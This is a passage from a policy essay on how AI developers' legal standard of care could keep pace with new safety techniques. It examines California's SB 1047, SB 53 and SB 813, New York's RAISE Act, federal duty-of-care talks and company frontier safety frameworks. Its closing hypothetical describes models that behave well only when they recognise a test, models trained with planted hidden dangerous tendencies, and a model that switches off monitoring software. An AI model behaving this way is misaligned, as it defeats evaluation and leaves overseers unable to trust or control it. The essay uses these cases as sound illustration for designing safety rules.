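Licensing is a less obvious source of income for AI developers than for saw makers, because AI developers often publish their safety methods, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Rivals can then catch up quickly and cheaply, which is good for safety but leaves the inventor with no fee. A stricter standard would still help the inventor, because rivals that had done nothing would lose their cost advantage. If that isn't enough to pay for the research, the government can subsidize it. Endres (2014) models a negligence rule that judges both a firm's emissions and its technology, combined with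 a research subsidy that reflects the benefits to other firms.

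## What do American AI laws and company commitments do now?

American states have mostly responded to the risks of advanced AI by making developers disclose how they manage those risks. Under California's law, the model for the others, the largest developers must review their safety policies every year, but they don't have to adopt a better technique when one appears. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. US senators discussed a federal duty of care in September 2026.

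### The duty California rejected

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Negligence law already required these companies to take reasonable care, but SB 1047 also listed the evidence that would count in judging whether they had, including whether a developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models.

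That comparison would have tied a company's duty of care to its rivals' progress. When one company adopted a better safeguard, its competitors' protocols would have started to look inferior, even if no official had acted. The bill made this evidence relevant but not conclusive, so a competitor could still have argued that the safeguard cost too much or did too little. The state's attorney general could have sought penalties over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt.

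Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he wanted regulation based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. His veto led to an expert working group, and then to a narrower bill that dropped the duty of reasonable care.

### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main requirements apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously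 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The California Governor's Office (2025) summarises this as describing how the company "has incorporated" them, which is stronger than the Act's wording. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it considers each new standard and adopts those it finds useful.

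The phrase "industry-consensus" also means the trigger comes late. This test resembles the lowest rung of the Kalkar ladder, where a method counts only once most practitioners accept it. A new safeguard that only its inventor uses is not a consensus practice, even if it works well.

Suppose a rival of Heron, the invented developer from earlier, publishes a much better filter in March. SB 53 doesn't require Heron to respond until its next annual review, when it must update its framework "as appropriate", and Heron can decide that no update is appropriate. When it releases its next model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but doesn't require them to.

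Under SB 53, Heron could also weaken its safeguards. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the Act doesn't require the change to be an improvement.

A developer could still make its own safety obligations rise automatically. The company must describe in its framework how it will update the document, including any criteria that trigger an update, and must then comply with it. Heron might promise to install, within six months, any filter that independent testers find twice as effective as its own at a similar price. If it broke that promise, the attorney general could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

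But the Act gives Heron little reason to make such a promise. A precise commitment is easy to break, and Heron could instead promise to "consider emerging methods," which is almost impossible to violate. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these are consistent with what they tell legislators and regulators. The penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue for even the smallest company covered, so embarrassment may be the stronger sanction.

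From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the Act's definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers covered, in light of technological developments and scientific literature. These recommendations concern which companies the Act covers, not the precautions those companies must take, and the legislature decides whether to accept them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly.

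SB 53 may do more to raise the standard of care indirectly. It leaves negligence law in place, and the legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The published frameworks make it easier to prove what due care involves. If Heron lacks a safeguard that its competitors' frameworks show they use, a lawyer suing Heron can cite those frameworks as evidence that the safeguard is practical.

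The public will learn less about failures. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from their frameworks. A plaintiff might therefore find good evidence that rivals use a filter, but very little about how often it fails.

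### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a new safeguard could have removed most of that risk cheaply, the state could have argued that releasing the model without it was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53, which removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

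Illinois has also passed a law based on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws, argues that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. Because the report does not treat SB 53 as the final answer, it recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models.

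This is a reasonable defence of disclosure while nobody knows which techniques work, but it is weaker for a technique already supported by good evidence. If a classifier costs very little and several companies have shown that it blocks most dangerous requests, regulators will learn little from another year of disclosure by a company without one.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Another Californian bill, SB 813, would originally have rewarded developers for following good practice. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 draft, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models whose developers exercised "heightened care" and complied with best practices. If a certified model injured someone, the developer would have had an "affirmative defense to liability" and could have defeated the claim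 by proving that the model was certified at the time of the injury, even if the developer had been careless.

The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and noted that it would not have covered intentional misconduct. A summary of an early draft, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, refers instead to a "legal presumption". The difference matters because a victim can overcome a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care by proving that the developer was careless, but that proof would not have defeated the affirmative defence.

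The draft allowed for changes in technology. Each certifying body would have decided how long its certificates lasted and which model updates required a new one. A body's designation would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it earlier if advances in technology had made the body's methods obsolete. But the attorney general could not have rewritten those methods. If researchers had shown that a certifier's main test missed half of all dangerous models, developers could have kept their protection until the certifier or the attorney general acted. Europe's presumption of conformity can cause a similar delay, but the consequences under the draft would have been worse, because injured people would have lost their claims in the meantime.

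The committee's analysts objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves victims to bear the losses. They also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier, and that applicants would audit their own independence from the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, often opponents on liability bills, both opposed it.

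Later drafts gave the state a larger role. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the version of 16 June 2026, which would have created a commission to write two kinds of standard. "Minimum compliance" standards would have covered what the law already required, while "advanced safety" standards would have identified systems that substantially exceeded those requirements and incorporated emerging best practices. Independent experts could have proposed advanced standards, and the commission would have reviewed both kinds at least once a year.

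Annual reviews would have been far more frequent than the eight-year reviews common in pollution law. The advanced standards would have been voluntary, and a developer would not have been liable merely for failing to meet one. But a plaintiff could have shown a jury an up-to-date official description of best practice, which no American AI law currently provides.

Newsom signed a much reduced version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no commission and neither kind of standard. California's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must regularly review the criteria and revise them as appropriate to reflect "technological developments, widely recognized industry standards, and emerging best practices".

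The criteria mainly determine who qualifies as an official auditor, rather than setting a standard for developers that keeps up with technology. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. An auditor that kept using a discredited test might lose its designation, but the developers it had audited wouldn't have to change anything.

Developers don't have to hire an auditor either. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Hurwitz and Lu found that American courts already treat compliance with most technical standards this way.

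Suppose Heron passes an audit in January 2029, researchers publish a better test in June, and Heron's chatbot helps a criminal in December. Heron can tell the jury about the audit, and the victim's expert can explain why Heron should have run the June test. Under the 2025 draft, a valid certificate would have ended the case. The signed law therefore allows the standard of care to change after an audit, but it gives developers much less reason to pay for one than the draft did. An unfavourable audit could presumably be relevant in court too.

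BSA, a software industry group, warned that SB 813 could favour particular methods and tests prematurely. It also feared that people would see a state-designated auditor as necessary even where other forms of accountability were more suitable. The second concern is plausible because, if most large developers hired designated auditors, plaintiffs could describe the audits as industry custom, and a company that refused one would have to explain its refusal to a jury. A voluntary law could therefore raise the standard of care without the agency requiring audits.

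### A federal duty of care

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would do much more than require disclosure. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of these risks.

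A second Reuters story, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test the developer's products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

A new technique's effect on the duty would depend on that missing definition. If "reasonable" had its usual meaning in negligence law, a developer might have to adopt a safeguard as soon as its benefits exceeded its cost. If the secretary could define the term by regulation, the obligation would rise only when the secretary changed the regulation. With no definition, companies would learn their obligations from the secretary's demands and any resulting court cases.

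Even an undefined duty would differ from negligence, because the government could enforce it before anyone was harmed and the developer would have to produce evidence that its precautions were adequate. The British "reasonably practicable" test also puts the burden of proof on the company.

The negotiators included Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They soon disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On 14 September, President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he might not sign a bill. Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that Congress had almost no time left to act before the November elections. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety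 talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the elections and January.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would override state laws for three years and, depending on its final wording, could suspend SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

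Outside Congress, much of the argument was about who should set the standard. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government instead of the companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Government-set standards would solve the problem of vague promises under SB 53. But the letter doesn't propose a way to keep those standards up to date, which pollution and workplace regulators have struggled with most.

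Anthropic also wants binding rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly committee quotes, that frontier models should undergo compulsory testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The company's accompanying proposal would require developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and to an unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the report's main claims.

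By October Anthropic was lobbying for a bill based on that proposal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which cites Politico's reporting. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, thresholds close to those in SB 53. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence.

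Under the reported terms, a better evaluation could quickly change a developer's position by showing that its model was above the threshold, which would let the government stop the release. A better safeguard would matter much less, because the government couldn't block a model below the threshold merely for lacking it. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar imbalance.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections on 3 November. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda when the new Congress meets in January, and predicts closer scrutiny of how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. But the Democratic majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a federal duty of care would need Trump's signature.

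### What the companies promise

SB 53 makes companies' own frameworks enforceable, so it matters what they promise to do when safety techniques improve or rivals take fewer precautions. Companies often revise their frameworks, and may drop a promise from the next version.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grew out of the idea of capability thresholds. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards, so the requirements rise mainly when models become more dangerous. If a company considers its present filter sufficient, it doesn't have to adopt a better one just because one exists.

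OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provides for a review at least once a year. It also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", a condition intended to prevent a race to the bottom.

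Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them, so its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a comparable clause. If a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

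Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's promise to match competitors' "safety efforts" is the closest any of these companies came to a standard that rises automatically. When a rival adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic has to keep up without waiting for a regulator or a court. But safety efforts are hard to compare, and Anthropic makes the comparison itself. The promise would also require less if every competitor relaxed its safeguards.

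The clauses that allow loosening rely on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse chatbots, and a filter would stop 90 of them if every developer used it. If one popular chatbot has no filter, 80 of those 90 may switch to it. Heron's filter would then stop only ten people, and Heron could argue that a cheaper, weaker filter would do almost as well.

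The other developer can use the same argument, because adding a filter to the rival chatbot also prevents few attacks as long as Heron's protection is weak. Each company can honestly conclude that its own safeguard achieves little, although the two together would stop 90 attacks. OpenAI's condition slows the weakening of safeguards but doesn't prevent it, because a company can lower its protection a long way and still be slightly more protective than a careless rival.

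American courts don't have to accept the argument, because *The T.J. Hooper* allows them to find a whole industry negligent. But someone harmed by an attacker who used Heron's chatbot would have to prove that the missing filter would have prevented the harm, and Heron could reply that the attacker would have used the other chatbot instead. If every developer had the same duty, that reply would be weaker, at least until attackers turned to models they could download from countries without such a duty.

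## How could a standard rise without freezing or chilling progress?

No law described so far requires developers to use a better safety technique from the day somebody publishes it. A legislature could write that rule in one sentence, and it would take effect without further decisions by a court, agency or committee.

### The case for a fully automatic rise

Courts and regulators often take years to respond to a new technique, so many verdicts will concern models that nobody uses any more. Fathom doubts that companies would learn anything from such a verdict about what reasonable care requires by then. A fully automatic rule would raise the standard without a lawsuit or review, and a company that wanted more time would have no official to lobby.

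Careful developers would also gain from a rule that binds every developer on the same day. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that some companies may not keep their safety practices up to date as AI advances, and that one company's irresponsibility could weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. If one developer spends $20 million a year on monitoring and a rival spends nothing, the rival can charge less or train a bigger model. A shared deadline removes that advantage. It also weakens the excuse that a safeguard is pointless while other developers go without it.

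The people at risk often have no other protection. A hospital can't avoid an attack by choosing a safer chatbot, because the attacker chooses the chatbot. Once researchers have found a cheap way to stop the attack, developers who delay using it expose the hospital to a risk it never accepted. If Casper and Mindermann are right that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, such delays have probably already harmed people.

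Ramakrishnan gives another reason not to rely on lawsuits after harm occurs. A company can't fully pay for a harm that costs more than the company is worth, so the prospect of paying gives it too little reason to be careful. A developer that has already caused such a harm may even take bigger risks while awaiting the verdict, hoping to earn enough to survive. An obligation that applies before anyone is hurt doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

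### The case against

Many published techniques don't work as well as their inventors hope. Suppose researchers publish twenty promising safeguards a year and only five work when outsiders test them. If publication triggers the duty, developers have to install all twenty, and the fifteen failures will cost money, slow their models and block useful work.

One company may also own the technique, as SawStop did. If an AI developer kept its method secret, its rivals might be unable to comply at any price.

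The rule would be especially hard on developers that publish their models' weights. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any liability for developing open-weight models would amount to strict liability in practice, because a company that hosts its model can always protect it better than one that releases the weights. If the best hosted safeguards set the standard for everyone, each improvement would bring the law closer to banning open weights without any legislature having voted for a ban.

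A rule that only adds requirements would keep the failed ones, like the phenol bath. AI developers could have to run last year's defeated filter alongside this year's.

A standard that rose automatically would also deny developers fair notice. A company could start breaking the law because of a new paper it hadn't read. Engineers might disagree about whether the new method was better, and the company would learn whether the law required it only when it was fined or sued. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) points out that large developers have compliance teams, while smaller ones may lack the money and expertise to follow different laws in every state. Smaller developers would find it even harder to keep up with the research than with those laws.

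Most of these problems have remedies, but nearly every remedy requires somebody to decide something, such as whether a technique works or when the duty should begin.

### Who should decide?

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rely mainly on the courts, rather than use lawsuits only to fill gaps until regulation arrives. One advantage of deciding case by case is that an unproven method doesn't become compulsory just because it is new.

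Dean Ball thinks this approach lets the wrong people set technical policy. He predicts that if the United States stays on its present course, judges and juries with "no particular expertise" will write the first substantive AI standards. In a comment on Hyperdimensional, he called leaving such decisions to random judges and juries "no way to run a civilization". Chance would also determine what those standards covered, because a court can rule only on the case in front of it. A freak accident might lead to a ruling on some minor feature years before any court considered biological weapons.

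Juries already judge surgeons and aircraft makers with the help of expert witnesses, so jurors' lack of expertise isn't decisive. The random order of cases is a more serious problem, because no witness can correct it.

Ball also compares AI to the telephone network. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the swindler used a phone, and he thinks developers need similar protection when customers misuse their models. But he acknowledges that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. A chatbot may also contribute more to a crime than a phone company does, for example by writing the criminal's software.

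The groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 want the government to set mandatory standards. An agency could deal with the worst dangers first and announce each duty in advance. Ball objects that doctors, lawyers and other professionals would lobby a central regulator to hold back AI products that compete with them. He also expects Congress to underfund the regulator, as he says it has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips.

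He and Fathom, where he was a fellow when he wrote the paper, prefer independent verifiers. Under his plan, the government would license several competing private bodies to set standards and check developers against them. These bodies might hire experts and revise their tests faster than an agency could, but developers would choose their own verifier and might prefer a lenient one. The Dispatch objects on political grounds that companies will volunteer only while liability remains unpleasant, so improving liability law would undermine the scheme. Officials would also have less reason to learn about the technology.

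Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would rely on voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society write together. They call this a "second-best" approach and concede that industry may capture the process, but they want critics to compare it with real regulators instead of an ideal one. That is fair, but a voluntary standard has little effect on a developer that ignores it unless a court or a statute gives it force.

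### Requiring results that someone has proved

A legislature can avoid locking in one technique by setting a performance target, as in pollution law. For AI, the target could be the share of attacks that safeguards must stop. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, similarly treats a different method as an advance in the state of the art if it is at least as safe and more efficient.

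A target is only useful if its test is good, and developers will tune their systems to whatever the test measures. Testers would therefore have to keep inventing new attacks, which would make it hard to compare scores from year to year.

To avoid requiring unproven methods, lawmakers can delay the duty to use a new safety technique until independent testers have confirmed that it works on several developers' models and every developer can buy or build it. The delay would also make companies less reluctant to develop safeguards, since they could try one without immediately raising the standard for themselves. But testing takes time and money, and a developer that preferred the old standard could refuse to let testers use its models, so the rule would have to require developers to cooperate.

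Fixed review dates and a grace period would give developers notice. The experts who led drafting of the Commission's chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance continuously.

The timetable makes a large difference to how soon a newly proven technique becomes binding. With annual reviews and a six-month grace period, the delay averages 12 months and can reach 18. Quarterly reviews with a three-month grace period would cut the average to four and a half months and the maximum to six. But developers might face new requirements four times a year, and the agency would need enough staff to keep up. The same experts complained that watching the technical frontier was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

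### Letting developers depart from the standard

Even a proven technique will suit some developers badly, so an adopt-or-explain duty requires a developer to either use the technique or justify not using it. Under the strict version in the Commission's chapter, signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

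Ball describes a looser version in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Companies or a standards body would define best practices, and a company that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. A company that ignored them could still sell its product, but would have to bear the risk or insure against it. This leaves room for a start-up with an unusual invention. It works less well for catastrophes, because neither the start-up nor its insurer could pay for one.

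Explanations can also become a formality. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies generate paperwork instead of making their systems safer. A regulator could reduce this by accepting only explanations that include test results, but somebody would have to read them and reject the bad ones.

Safe harbours give developers a reason to adopt a technique voluntarily. In Ball's plan, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier would audit the developer every year and could withdraw the protection. If a certifier was negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. But if one certifier covered most of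 the industry, revoking its licence would punish careful companies along with careless ones, and officials might be reluctant to do it.

An expiry date would make legal protection less likely to freeze safety practices. If protection lapses after a year, or as soon as a newer requirement takes effect, the developer has to meet the current requirements to keep it. Under the first draft of California's SB 813, by contrast, an outdated certificate could have stayed valid until an official or the certifier intervened.

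Even a short-lived safe harbour leaves some injured people without compensation. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit complete protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise.

Regulators also need the authority to withdraw a requirement that has stopped working. Companies will use this procedure to attack requirements that are effective but expensive, so regulators should demand evidence as strong as they needed to impose the requirement. If attackers have plainly defeated a safeguard, however, a long review would only waste money, so regulators could suspend the requirement at once and make developers report how they will control the danger instead.

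### Sharing test results and techniques

Developers will look harder for faults if a bad test result doesn't immediately help the people suing them. Signatories to the Commission's chapter agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A legislature could go further and stop plaintiffs from using a prompt report to prove negligence, much as Rule 407 does for later repairs. Permanent protection would let a company report a danger and then do nothing about it, so the protection could end after 60 days unless the company had acted.

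The law could also make important tests compulsory, as Ramakrishnan recommends. Outside researchers need protection so that a developer can't sue them or close their accounts for attacking its model in good faith.

If only one company's method can meet a target, the regulator could require the company to license it for a fee. Suppose a company called Heron spent $30 million inventing a filter, and its four rivals each pay $2 million a year to use it. Heron would recover its costs in just under four years. Without a fee, Heron would have less reason to fund its next project, but an excessive fee would let it profit from its rivals' legal obligation to meet the target.

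Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, may complicate voluntary sharing. Ball thinks developers that exchange safety information directly risk an investigation, so he wants a neutral intermediary to handle it. He cites the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. (Leading developers founded the forum, so some people may question its neutrality.)

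Drawing on the smog case, lawmakers could protect exchanges of test methods, known attacks and finished safeguards, while leaving courts free to strike down agreements on prices or adoption dates. The carmakers in that case were accused of agreeing on adoption dates.

### The trouble with "most recent edition"

A legislature could avoid running its own reviews by requiring developers to follow the latest edition of a private standard. Justia's *Protz v. Workers Compensation Appeals Board (majority)* shows the legal danger. Mary Ann Protz hurt her knee at work in 2007, and Pennsylvania law required a doctor to rate her impairment using "the most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's guides. The doctor rated it at 10%, and any rating below 50% let her employer seek a limit on how long she could receive benefits.

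The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the provision in 2017. WorkCompWriter's *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of “Most Recent” AMA Guides* (2017) explains that a legislature may adopt an existing private standard, but may not adopt future editions without limiting what their authors can do. The association could have changed its formula so that almost every worker reached 50%, or almost none. It could have revised the guides every ten years or every ten weeks, and it didn't have to hold hearings or invite public comment.

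New editions could also take effect without warning. In a 2010 case cited in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2015), a court rejected a state agency's grace period for a new edition because the statute required the "most recent" one.

In October 2018 Pennsylvania's legislature replaced a standard that could change without its consent with a particular printing of the sixth edition, which remains the standard until lawmakers change it. Sherri Connelly, who had injured her wrist in 1994, objected that this edition could become obsolete. McCullough (2026), in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, rejected her challenge on 31 August, following earlier rulings that the legislature may adopt an existing edition as its standard.

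Courts elsewhere have been more permissive. In 1996 New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a similar law, partly because the medical association was impartial and the legislature could not realistically write medical standards itself. An AI standards committee full of developers' employees might seem less impartial. Alaska's compromise would suit AI well. Within 90 days of a new edition, a public board must meet to choose the date the state will start using it.

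A private standard also has to be specific enough to follow. *AI Malpractice* (2024) quotes Choi's complaint that much of the AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is "underdetermined". Mueller and Yoo observe that detailed specifications give clearer guidance but become obsolete sooner. Detailed standards therefore need the most frequent updates, and those updates change people's obligations the most, so a court has good reason to want an official to approve them.

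### One complete rule

A legislature could combine these choices in a rule like this one, with invented figures:

1. An agency lists results that large developers must achieve. Each entry sets a test and a minimum score, and developers may use any method that reaches it.
2. The agency may add an entry only after two independent testers have confirmed the result on at least two developers' models. Every developer must be able to obtain a suitable method at a fair price, and developers must give the testers access.
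3. The agency decides on new entries every April and October, after public comment. Each one becomes binding six months later.
4. A developer that misses a target must show that it controls the risk equally well in another way, or that compliance would be grossly disproportionate in cost.
5. Courts presume that a developer meeting every current entry took reasonable care against the listed risks. A victim can rebut the presumption, and it lapses if the developer falls behind a new entry.
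6. The agency must suspend an entry within 30 days of receiving good evidence that it no longer works. Developers must then report what they will do instead.
7. A developer that promptly reports a bad test result has 60 days to act before a plaintiff can use the report to prove negligence.

In January 2028 a university team publishes a way to detect models that behave well only when they recognise a test. The team hides its test inside copies of real users' work, with personal details removed. To measure how well this works, it trains some models to have a hidden dangerous tendency. The usual evaluation exposes 20% of them, while the new one exposes 80%.

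No developer has to use the method yet, although ordinary negligence law still applies. By August, two outside groups have tested it on models from Heron and a rival, and it has exposed 70% and 64% of the planted faults. Small developers comment that they have too few conversations to copy, so the university offers everyone a free set. In October the agency adds an entry requiring developers to use a test that catches at least 60% of planted faults. The entry becomes binding in April 2029, 15 months after the method's publication.

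Heron tries the method early and finds that its newest model sometimes switches off monitoring software. Heron reports this and, within six weeks, stops the model from working unsupervised. The rival prefers its own method, which examines signals inside the model. That method catches 66%, so the rival complies without using the university's. By November, newer models can recognize the copied work, and the university's test catches only 25%. The agency suspends the entry, and Heron has people approve its agents' riskier actions until someone finds a better test.

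The rule could still go wrong. A developer might release a dangerous model during the 15 months before the entry becomes binding. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, in which case developers could earn the presumption of reasonable care by passing a poor test. Even if the 60% score were accurate, a model that passed would still have about a 4% chance of being dangerous in the earlier example, where one model in ten is dangerous.

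Heron might meanwhile invent a test that catches 90% and keep it secret, because publishing it could lead the agency to raise the target. A licence fee would persuade Heron to disclose the test only if the fee was worth more to the company than the easier standard.

The agency might also miss its deadlines, as the EPA often has. The legislature could make a confirmed result binding automatically if the agency didn't decide in time. But the private testers' findings would then become law without any official's approval, and a court that followed *Protz* might strike the rule down.
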